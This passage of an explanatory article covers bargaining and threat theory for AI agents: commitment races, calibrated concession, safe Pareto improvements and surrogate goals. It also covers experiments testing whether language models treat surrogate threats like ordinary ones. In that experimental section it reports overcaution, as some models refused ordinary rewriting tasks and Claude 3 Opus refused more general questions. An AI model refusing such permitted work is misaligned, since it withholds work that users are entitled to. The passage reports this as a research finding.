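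Removing the remaining reward is difficult because some conditional harms seem legitimate. One reader gave the example of a homeowner ready to defend her gold against a thief. Her readiness makes stealing less attractive, and a standard under which the thief ignored it would be bad. Conditional threats are also hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. "I will damage your stall if you come to the beach" and "I will leave your stall alone if you stay away" can describe the same policy. To tell them apart, Rosa needs to know how Sam would have treated her if he had not been trying to influence her. A driver has to ask the same question about a boulder.

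When players cannot pay each other, a game can also have several ROSE points, so two agents who both accept the ROSE value as their standard may still disagree about which point is fair. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over the choice, using the worst remaining ROSE point for each player as a limit on what that player can lose. Repeating this should narrow the disagreement, but Diffractor has not proved that it does. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, subject to the loser's right to walk away.

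Later work on the CoCo value shows that a player may have threat power without anything like a weapon. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the value to games whose state changes with the players' actions. In a three-player example, no group can threaten the others over the game as a whole, but a version of the value that divides the gains one step at a time still gives the players unequal shares, because some have more power to steer the game towards valuable states.

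Diffractor has also looked for a replacement for the ROSE value that doesn't reward conditional threats. The first candidate had the same weakness. Diffractor then reported a second one that provably avoids it, but warned that a lot of work remained. Diffractor had not published a post describing the second candidate by December 2024.

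## Two agents who commit before seeing each other's commitment

Agents with different ideas of a fair split can limit their losses as long as each still responds to the other's proposals. They can't do this if both commit before they meet.

In the shop example, the owner pays if the customer has already signed a contract that makes him sue if she refuses. But she could have signed her own contract the day before, under which she forfeits $3,000 if she ever pays such a claim. A customer who saw it would have had no reason to sign his. If both sign on the same morning, unaware of each other, she refuses, he sues, and each loses $2,000.

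### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that consequentialists will want to commit as early as they can. He uses the term for agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless doing so would damage its reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

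An agent commits first, whatever the clock time, if the other learns of its commitment before making one of its own, whether by watching, reasoning or simulation. This puts agents under pressure to commit before they have thought for long, because further thought may reveal a commitment that they would then have to accommodate. All of them would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. Becoming updateless is part of the same race to commit, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

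In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

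Both standards are reasonable, but they can give very different splits. Suppose the systems have $10 to divide and the first has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each system $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $3.33 and the second $6.67. If the first system uses the Nash solution and the second uses Kalai-Smorodinsky, each regards the other's claim as bullying.

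Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a crude commitment, because the pressure to commit early may make it act before it is wise enough to see the problem. He also thinks AI systems might be more prone to such conflicts than people. They could bind themselves permanently by altering their own code and prove more easily that they had done so. Some would be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation might restrain them less. He was not certain that the problem is a big one, but he recalled once resolving to be updateless from then on and was glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

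### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10, Yudkowsky follows the calibrated rule and agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, which makes the demand unprofitable. Committing earlier does not help the person making the demand, because Yudkowsky's probability of agreeing does not depend on when the commitment was made.

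He also does not treat someone who demands $6 as an enemy. He would not try to find out what they most want to avoid and threaten them with it, because he does not want to encourage a world full of agents who do that. In the example of the two AI systems, the first could accept the second's demand for $6.67 slightly less than three times in four. They would usually reach an agreement and never go to war.

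Yudkowsky expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case. He had invented timeless decision theory, an early form of LDT, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

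DiGiovanni rejects the comparison in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, whereas bargainers want different outcomes, and greater intelligence may not bring them closer together.

Even the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining problem if the players can randomise together. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, one player could insist on defecting 30% of the time while the other always cooperates. The first would average 3.6 and the other 2.1, which is slightly better than the 2 from mutual defection.

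### The same argument from the other side

The calibrated rule deters a threatener only if he predicts the target's policy and adapts to it. But the target does not adapt to his policy, because doing so would let him exploit her. DiGiovanni argues that she therefore cannot be very confident that he will adapt to hers. He may expect many people to give in to a demand that cannot be changed, and so make his demand without considering how she would respond.

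The rule would also work if nearly every capable agent adopted it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have faced different opponents may learn different methods.

Martín Soto sharpened the objection in a reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a player who checks whether the other player follows the calibrated rule and which division the other considers fair. The further that division is from the first player's own idea of fairness, the more severely the first player punishes the other.

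Suppose Carol thinks an equal split of $10 is fair, while Dan thinks he deserves $6. If he finds that she holds to her standard, he walks away half the time without making an offer. The rest of the time he demands $6, and she accepts about five times in six. If each defers to the other's standard, they split the dollar that neither claims. Carol's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dan accepts Carol's standard | Dan insists on his own |
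|---|---|---|
| Carol accepts Dan's standard | $4.50, $5.50 | $4.00, $6.00 |
| Carol insists on her own | $5.00, $5.00 | $1.67, $2.50 |

If Dan adapts to Carol, she should insist, because he would rather have $5 than $2.50. If Carol adapts to Dan, he should insist, because she would rather have $4 than $1.67. The argument for her policy therefore supports his equally well. The table is a game of Chicken, in which insisting corresponds to going straight.

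Being updateless does not solve this problem. DiGiovanni accepts that it can protect an agent from careless commitments, such as one made without considering another reasonable standard. But two updateless agents will each avoid using any information that would weaken their bargaining position, including what the other has demanded. They then choose simultaneously, and each has a reason to insist if it expects the other to give way.

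With these payoffs, Carol does better by insisting if she thinks there is less than an 18% chance that Dan will insist. For Dan, the threshold is 17%. If each puts the chance at 10%, insisting is the best choice for both given their beliefs, so both insist and together they lose $5.83 of the $10.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side refuses to look at it. In Chicken, for example, a driver can put on a blindfold, and then her opponent gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel. The reply was that wearing a blindfold is rather like a commitment, because the driver binds herself to act on what she already believes and hopes that her opponent will see the blindfold and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds, each has to guess what the other will do.

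DiGiovanni also doubts that both sides would accept an arrangement to limit the damage, such as Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal that they work through lists of bargains that get steadily worse for both. Suppose Dan thinks Carol is 90% likely to give in to a demand for $8 because she fears ending up with nothing. He expects $7.20 from making that demand. If he agreed to the lists, she would have much less to fear from a disagreement and would ask for more, so he refuses. She could promise not to raise her demand, but he could trust that promise only if he knew what she would have demanded if he had refused.

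### Economic models of simultaneous commitment

Economists had found a similar problem in ordinary bargaining, without assuming that bargainers can read each other's minds. Vincent Crawford (1982) showed that two bargainers who take up positions at the same time, before they know how much they would lose by backing down, can end in deadlock even if both are rational. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) developed the idea further.

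In a simplified version with $10, each player either waits or tries, at a tiny cost, to commit to taking all the money. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and a player whose attempt fails can still negotiate. If neither player is committed, they split the money equally. If only one is committed, the other lets it take everything, since resisting would gain nothing. If both are committed, both get nothing. The table shows a player's expected winnings, ignoring the cost of trying.

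| | The other waits | The other tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Try to commit | $9.50 | $0.95 |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. They end in conflict 81% of the time, and each expects 95 cents instead of $5. If attempts succeed with probability *q*, the chance of conflict is *q*², as Ellingsen and Miettinen also found in their fuller model. But if attempts never fail, trying to commit gains nothing against someone who is certain to commit, and one possible outcome is that one player waits and the other takes everything.

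The race depends on the assumption that a player who has not committed always gives in. Suppose such a player instead follows the calibrated rule and accepts a demand for the whole $10 slightly less than half the time. Trying to commit then brings slightly less than $5 if the other player waits, and slightly less than 50 cents if the other also tries. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither player has a reason to commit. This supports Yudkowsky's reply, provided each player expects the other to follow the rule. A player who expects the other to give in will still try to commit.

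### When the rule stops paying

The dispute therefore depends largely on how many counterparts adapt to the target's policy and how many have already committed. Suppose some proposers demand $6 whatever Carol does, while the rest do so only if it pays. If she always accepts, everyone demands $6 and she gets $4 each time. If she follows the calibrated rule, she gets $5 from those who adapt and about $3.33 from those who are committed. The rule earns her more as long as fewer than 60% of proposers are committed.

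The same calculation works for other threats. Let *d* be what the target loses by conceding, compared with fair dealing, and *h* what she loses if the threatener carries out the threat. If she concedes with probability *p*, she saves *d* on each threatener she deters and loses an extra (1 − *p*)(*h* − *d*) on each one who is committed. This is better than always conceding as long as the committed share is below

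*d*/(*d* + (1 − *p*)(*h* − *d*)).

For flat refusal, *p* is zero and the limit is *d*/*h*. The table applies both limits to earlier examples, with *p* at the calibrated threshold.

| Demand or threat | Calibrated rule beats always conceding if the committed share is below | Flat refusal does so below |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping $6 out of $10 | 60% | 20% |
| Keeping $9 out of $10 | 90% | 80% |
| Going straight in Chicken | 51% | 3% |
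| Suing the shop owner | 63% | 25% |
| Pressing Alice's button | 14% | 10% |
| Publishing a secret, with $5,000 of harm | 20% | 20% |
| Publishing a secret, with $1,000,000 of harm | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The calibrated rule can still work against many committed opponents when carrying out a threat leaves the threatener much worse off. When it leaves the threatener only slightly worse off but does enormous harm to the target, even a few committed opponents make resistance a mistake. These limits assume that threateners would keep demanding the same amount from a target who always concedes. They would probably demand more, which strengthens the case for resisting.

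The share of agents who commit is not fixed either, because agents decide whether to commit based on whom they expect to meet. As with the doves in the ultimatum game, a few people who always concede can make an unfair demand profitable. If everyone else follows the rule with the small margin used earlier, committing to demand $6 is profitable once about 1% of people always concede.

If everyone else accepted the $6 demand only 80% of the time, committing would raise a proposer's payoff only if more than one person in six always conceded. But Carol's payoff against a committed proposer would fall from $3.33 to $3.20, and the rule would beat always conceding only if fewer than 56% were committed, instead of 60%.

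Carol may also be wrong about the share of proposers who are committed. Suppose she believes it is 20% when it is 80%. She expects the rule to earn her $4.67 a game, but it earns $3.67, less than the $4 she would get by always accepting. She could plan to start conceding if she met enough committed proposers, but proposers who foresaw this would have a reason to commit so that she would meet more of them.

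Soto sees a general trade-off here between learning from experience and keeping one's bargaining power. The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested that an agent could get much of the benefit of both by being updateless some of the time. Soto, in *All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies*, agreed that an agent facing the same problem five times can use what it has learned on some occasions and ignore it on others, though it still has to choose one or the other each time.

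### Do fair demands have an advantage?

Yudkowsky denied that highly capable agents would compete over who is more sophisticated, with the winner taking $9. He expects them to bargain in a way that gives neither a reason to try to outthink the other, as long as both are intelligent enough to understand this. Against an opponent who did compete this way, he would refuse every offer below $9, and no amount of sophistication on the opponent's part would change that.

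Soto accepted that an agent could adopt such a policy but asked why most would. The principle that an agent should not reward attempts to outthink it is itself an idea of fairness that others may not share. A new AI system might instead believe that most others are simulating it and adapting to what they find, which would give it a reason to be stubborn. Soto added that refusing may be bad for the opponent, who ends up with nothing, but it also hurts the agent, who loses the dollar it was offered.

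Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations well. He worries that the AI systems people build may not be that rational, or may have to make important commitments before they are. But he gives several reasons to think that fair demands have an advantage. An exploitative commitment benefits the agent who makes it only if enough others give in. It wastes resources and leads to fights with agents who resist exploitation, and others may join forces against anyone who makes it.

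He also thinks few agents will start out as pure consequentialists. Evolution and culture have given people defences against exploitation, and AI systems may learn some of these defences from people. Once an agent understands commitment races, it has a reason to stop being a consequentialist. History also offers evidence about which ideas of fairness have worked between people from different cultures.

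DiGiovanni accepts much of this. He does not expect aggressive demands to be normal, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, and evolution tends to favour a preference for equal treatment. But an agent with unusual values or beliefs might still find an aggressive demand worth the risk. Suppose a conflict would still leave Dan with the equivalent of $3. Demanding $9 would be better for him than accepting $5 if he thought Carol was more than one third likely to give in. If a conflict left him with nothing, the threshold would be 56%.

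Dan's demand may have been his best choice given what he knew, even if it turns out badly. Kokotajlo also concedes that someone who wants to resist exploitation has the same reason to commit early as someone who wants to exploit others. He thinks fairness probably has the advantage, but he is far from confident that the advantage is large enough to remove the problem.

### No derivation from logical decision theory

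Nobody in these exchanges derives the calibrated rule from a formal version of LDT. The formula is simple arithmetic once the fair point is given, but a derivation would have to start from the payoffs and what the agent knows about its opponent, then show that an LDT agent would treat $5 as fair and randomise when the opponent demands $6. It would also have to explain when the opponent's policy depends on the agent's.

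Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (another member of the LDT family), had been thinking about this problem since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to generalise that reasoning or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He thought it equally plausible that there is no neat solution, and that agents will either try to win the race as cleverly as they can or mix racing with cooperation.

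Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have, which rule out some naive proposals, but he did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles.

Kokotajlo thinks there may be no simple algorithm that does well among many different agents who can learn about each other and rewrite themselves. He suggests that a wise person might do better than any such algorithm. He also suggests giving an ordinary utility maximizer a test for whether an act would amount to being exploited, and forbidding any act that would. This would work only if opponents could not find exploitative demands that the test missed, and it might make the agent turn down good bargains.

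### Slowing the race

Some proposals would give agents more time before their commitments become final. A protocol called Boomerang does this with a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. It has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, the agent can decide to withdraw it.
2. The agent submits this decision in a scrambled form that nobody else can read, and reveals it after the delay. It therefore cannot use the decision to put pressure on others during the delay.
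3. An agent can make its decision depend on someone else's only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

In the protocol's example, Alice and Bob play Chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second gets −20. If they crash, each gets −100. The delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw if Alice does not. She keeps her commitment, and he swerves.

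A fourth rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. He proposes that they both stop, and that he publicly admit she is braver and pay her 1. She ends up with 11 instead of 10, and he with −1 instead of −20.

The protocol prevents the crash, but it still rewards whoever commits first. Bob always gives way, so any driver who is reliably faster can exploit him. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be first, each averages −5 without the fourth rule and 5 with it. Nothing forces Bob to give way, though, and he might go straight to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents must also be unable to commit convincingly outside the system, which the proposal treats as the hardest part. Someone who already has an advantage in making commitments would have little reason to join.

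Kokotajlo proposes that an agent keep studying bargaining in general but not work out what particular opponents might commit to until it has found a policy with good properties. A commenter on his post suggested committing only to a procedure. When two agents meet, they would agree on a model of their situation and then apply a standard such as the Nash solution. This would let them use everything they had learned by then, but they could still disagree about which standard to apply.

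The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that agents also honour the commitments they would have made before knowing who they were or what they valued. From behind this "veil of ignorance", they would have wanted to avoid destructive races. Soto replied that there might be, say, five equally natural ways to set up the veil, each favouring different agents. The agents would then have to bargain over which one to use.

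*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can think for as long as it likes before it commits, and only then look at what the other agent has done. If their claims overlap, graded penalties prevent a disaster. In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

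More generally, if both claim 50 + *e* percent, the final share *u* satisfies

*u* = (50 − *e*) − ½(50 + *e* − *u*),

which gives *u* = 50 − 3*e*. Small overlaps are therefore fairly cheap, but if both claim 60%, each gets only 20%, and if both claim two thirds, nothing is left.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for any opponent who had committed to an ultimatum without foreseeing that exception. This would improve the agent's results against such opponents without encouraging more of them, because anyone influenced by the exception would not qualify for it. Parfit's islander could make a similar exception for a genuine lapse of memory. But if many agents do this, the best strategy may be to commit without thinking, which would bring back the race to commit first.

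A commenter replied that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent who made that decision has since turned itself into a "rock" that cannot respond. If many agents became rocks to hide their origins, others would become suspicious of every rock. The post's author thought this might be right. The argument requires that refusals influence opponents whose minds may be much simpler than the refuser's.

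These proposals are meant to prevent incompatible demands, or at least to limit the damage when demands overlap slightly. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as without it, however the bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni considers it the closest to a general solution, though not a complete one. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he is a researcher, published a research agenda on the subject.

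## Directing threats at a substitute goal

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. The target comes to care about something otherwise worthless to it, so that others threaten that thing instead of what it already values. Carrying out such a threat destroys nothing of real value to the target. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, and Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

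A person cannot easily decide to care about something new, but someone who leaves decisions to an AI agent may be able to choose what the agent cares about. Suppose Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob has left the decision to an agent that pays half the time, Alice expects to gain $250, so she makes the threat, and Bob expects to lose $5,500.

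Suppose that before Alice makes her demand, Bob gives the agent a surrogate goal that makes it care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her pressing the button. Alice can then threaten to burn $500 unless the agent pays. The agent still pays half the time, and Alice still expects $250. But when the agent refuses, she burns her own money and Bob loses nothing, so his expected loss falls from $5,500 to $500.

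Both threats earn Alice the same, so she has no reason yet to prefer the new one. Bob can give her a reason by having the agent respond to a threat to burn $490 as it would to a threat to press the button. She then expects $255 from threatening to burn money and $250 from threatening to press the button. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests a larger discount if she is not sure the surrogate goal is genuine, to compensate her for the risk.

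### Why the chance of concession must stay the same

The table shows what happens if the agent responds differently to the two threats. In each case, the agent pays half the time when Alice threatens to press the button, which earns her $250 on average.

| Agent pays when she threatens to burn $500 | Alice expects from that threat | Threat she prefers | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | $100 | Pressing the button | $5,500 |
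| 50% of the time | $250 | Neither | $500 if she threatens to burn money |
| 70% of the time | $550 | Burning money | $700 |

If the agent concedes less often to the surrogate threat, Alice keeps using the button threat and the surrogate goal achieves nothing. If it concedes more often, Bob still does better against Alice than he did without a surrogate goal, but he becomes easier for others to exploit. For example, someone who would have to spend $1,200 to carry out the same threat would lose $100 on average against an agent that pays half the time, but gain $340 against one that pays 70% of the time.

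Bob also does not have to work out how often his agent should concede, because the chance of conceding stays the same. If he instead offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what she could otherwise get from him. Unlike a commitment to refuse every threat, a surrogate goal does not make Alice worse off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann's original post, warns against choosing a surrogate goal that overlaps with what the target already values. If the surrogate goal is to prevent murder, a death threat threatens both the surrogate goal and the original one. Even when the goals are separate, a threatener may threaten both to make the threat as large as possible. Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal with no upper limit might be safer than an all-or-nothing one. Preventing money from being burned is one such goal,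 since a threatener can make a bigger threat by threatening to burn more.

Private information is another obstacle, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. The two sides may not know how attractive each threat is. If pressing the button really costs Alice only $300, she expects $350 from threatening to press it, so she will not switch to burning $500.

### Combining it with calibrated concession

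Calibrated concession limits how often a target suffers harm, while a surrogate goal limits how bad the harm is. The table compares how the two work against people who make threats whatever the target's policy is. Its examples are Alice's button and the blackmailer who demands $1,000 to keep a secret, where publishing would cost him $10 and do $5,000 worth of harm. With a surrogate goal, the threats in these examples are instead to burn $500 and $10, respectively.

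| Target's policy | Loss from the button | With a surrogate goal | Loss from the secret | With a surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Calibrated concession | about $7,000 | about $333 | about $4,960 | about $10 |
| Flat refusal | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

Calibrated concession barely helps against the blackmailer, but a surrogate goal removes nearly all of the loss, provided that he accepts the substitute.

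A surrogate goal can make flat refusal better than calibrated concession, but only if few enough threateners ignore the surrogate. In the button example, if a threatener ignores it and presses the button anyway, a target who has switched to flat refusal loses $10,000 instead of about $7,000. Calibrated concession remains the better policy there if more than one stubborn threatener in ten ignores the surrogate. Switching also gives threateners a reason to ignore the surrogate if they expect the target to refuse more often once they have accepted it.

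A target who combines the two methods needs a slightly larger margin. If Bob's agent pays 33% of the time, just under the threshold of one third, Alice loses $5 on average by threatening to press the button. If he still pays 33% of the time but also lets her burn $490 instead of $500, she gains about $2 on average.

### Experiments with language models

An agent with a surrogate goal must respond to a threat against that goal exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this.

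They built 101 scenarios, each with several versions of the same threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

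Some models seemed inclined never to give in to anything. This would have made the task trivial, since a model that refuses every threat already treats them all alike. Models also often gave in to pointless threats. The researchers therefore instructed them to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

1. **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user.
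2. **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
3. **A three-step procedure** asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in.
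4. **The same procedure with a fine-tuned translator** uses a model trained specifically for the rewriting step.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated how often the model gave in. They then squared the difference between its rate for the surrogate threat and its original rate for the ordinary threat. With so few samples, chance alone produces large differences. Two models that both give in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this sampling error. A corrected value of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about three points.

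The single prompt did much worse than the other methods. The table summarises the main results, and its last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. In these scenarios, a model with a properly limited surrogate goal should behave as it did before.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Effect on responses to ordinary threats | Change when there is no threat |
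|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Poor | Substantial | Just over 5%, or more than 10% if the model answers without reasoning first |
| Fine-tuning | Best | Very small | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | Very small | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects. If the model detects no surrogate threat, it answers the original question as usual. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores.

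In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4.

These models are now more than two years old, so newer ones may do better. More importantly, the scenarios were fixed texts, with no threatener who could choose what to threaten. The experiments therefore show that a model can treat the two threats nearly alike, but not that a threatener would switch to threatening the surrogate. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat in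 future work.

### Safe Pareto improvements in general

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer put surrogate goals into a more general framework. Each party leaves a game to a delegate without knowing how the delegates will play it. The parties can instead have their delegates play a different game, for example one with different payoffs. This change is a safe Pareto improvement if, however the delegates play, every party does at least as well by its real payoffs as it would have in the original game. Showing that a change meets this condition requires a few mild assumptions about the delegates.

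DiGiovanni states the idea without mentioning delegates. Let *p* be the strategies that the parties would have used, *f*(*p*) the strategies after the change, and *uᵢ* the payoff to party *i*. The change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*p*)

for every party *i* and every *p* that they might have used. Agreeing to toss a coin in Chicken does not qualify. Each driver then expects 2, but one who would have gone straight while the other swerved would have got 5.

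A simulated war can qualify. Two countries that would otherwise fight over territory agree to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair division, but they do have to agree on the chances. One may insist on this lottery while the other accepts only even odds, and if neither gives way, they may still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

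### When each side has a reason to take part

Even when a change benefits everyone compared with their original strategies, each party can still have a reason not to take part. In 2024, DiGiovanni and two co-authors published conditions under which agents that can read each other's code will each choose to take part. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise this result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

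Each agent submits a program that makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, each program proposes outcomes that are better for both agents than the conflict. An agent can propose a set of these outcomes, which makes it easier to find one that both accept.

The result guarantees each agent at least what it would get from its least preferred Pareto optimal outcome. In Chicken, this is the outcome where the driver swerves while the other goes straight, and the driver who swerves gets −1. Two drivers who would otherwise crash and get −100 each are therefore guaranteed at least −1 each.

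They could achieve this if both swerved and each gave up 1. If both swerved without giving anything up, each would get 0, so a driver facing someone committed to going straight would do better by holding out than by yielding. To avoid rewarding holding out, each agent offers the other no more than it would have got by conceding completely. Macé and colleagues show that their assumptions do not support a higher guarantee.

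The guarantee doesn't help the responder in the ultimatum game. Her least preferred efficient outcome is that the proposer keeps all $10, which leaves her with nothing, the same as if she refused. The guarantee helps a player only when conflict would be worse for her than surrender.

It rests on four assumptions:

- Every agent knows all the payoffs and possible strategies.
- The agents commit independently. Each either thinks that its choice is negligible evidence about the others' choices or ignores such evidence, as a CDT agent does.
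- Every agent can verify what the others have committed to.
- No agent expects the others to bargain harder because it has agreed to renegotiate.

Two LDT agents who believe they reason alike would not meet the independence condition. Yudkowsky's 2013 lists of worsening bargains give the same guarantee if everyone uses them, but he did not prove that each agent would choose to use them.

### Friendly and Clippy

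DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives an example of an agent that refuses to use these lists. Friendly is an AI system that shares human values, and Clippy is one that does not. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and does not mind conflict much anyway. Clippy refuses for the same reason as Dan, who expected Carol to ask for more once the lists protected her from the worst outcome. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should not be so confident, but thinks that this needs a separate argument.

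This can happen even when conflict is very harmful, as with the payoffs from Chicken. Suppose Clippy plans to go straight and thinks there is a 1% chance that Friendly will too. Without an agreement, Clippy expects 3.95. An agreement would raise both sides' payoff from a crash to −1. If Clippy thinks that Friendly would then go straight half the time, it expects only 2 from agreeing, so it would refuse. If Friendly's chance of going straight stayed at 1%, Clippy would expect 4.94 and would agree.

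Clippy has reason to worry. Once Friendly can count on getting −1 instead of −100 if both go straight, going straight is never worse for Friendly than swerving, and it is the better choice if Clippy swerves. The same is true for Clippy. If both always go straight, each gets −1, less than the 2 each would expect from a coin toss.

As with Carol, a promise from Friendly not to raise its demand is hard to trust. Many other things might influence Friendly before it makes its demand, so checking what it would have done otherwise may be much harder than checking an ordinary commitment. The promise must also account for what Friendly would have concluded about Clippy if Clippy had refused to take part.

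### What remains unsolved

DiGiovanni lists what Friendly would have to promise among the Center's open problems. An agent might have to promise to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter promise is to demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out, leaving no agreement to fall back on. It meets the weaker condition but not the stricter one, and researchers have not settled which is necessary.

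The assumptions behind the 2024 result also need more work. Unpublished research suggests that the main argument does not depend on agents committing independently, but the Center has yet to check what happens when one agent can announce its commitment first. The assumption that others will not bargain harder may fail if they look only at whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements and demand more from those that do. One algorithm in the 2024 paper also gives others little to lose by demanding more, because it offers a fallback to anyone willing to renegotiate, however much they demand. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the Center has yet to confirm it.

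A surrogate goal might avoid the need to verify what an agent would have done in other circumstances. If Bob leaves all his bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, Alice may only have to check that the agent has that goal. It then matters whether the demands are set before or after the agent gets the goal. An agent that already cares about Alice's money has a reason not to provoke her into burning it, but if Bob sets the demands first, knowing that she will burn only her own money, he has less reason to avoid provoking her.

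Developers may also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The company could have prevented this by allowing the system to adopt a surrogate goal without approval if nobody was left to give it.

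## Kidnapping for ransom and ransomware

Families, companies and governments have tried paying ransoms, refusing to pay, and mixing the two. Their experience is evidence about whether conceding invites more threats and whether a declared refusal deters them.

### A model of one kidnapping

Two years after describing the chain-store paradox, Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, analysed a ransom demand as a game between one kidnapper and one family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out its steps:

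1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, demands a ransom *R*.
2. The family offers an amount *x*, which can be anything from nothing to *R*.
3. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger at a low offer. The chance of this is *a*(1 − *x*/*R*), where *a* is between 0 and 1.
4. If he stays calm, he chooses between taking the money and killing the hostage anyway.
5. The police catch him with probability *q*. If he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

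A kidnapper who stays calm never kills the hostage, because killing brings him no money and would not reduce his punishment. His threat works only because he may lose his temper, much like the threat made by Schelling's man with bloodshot eyes.

The family weighs the money it could save by haggling against the risk of provoking him. If the hostage's death would be as bad for it as losing *W*, the largest ransom it will pay in full is

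*R* = *aW*/((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)).

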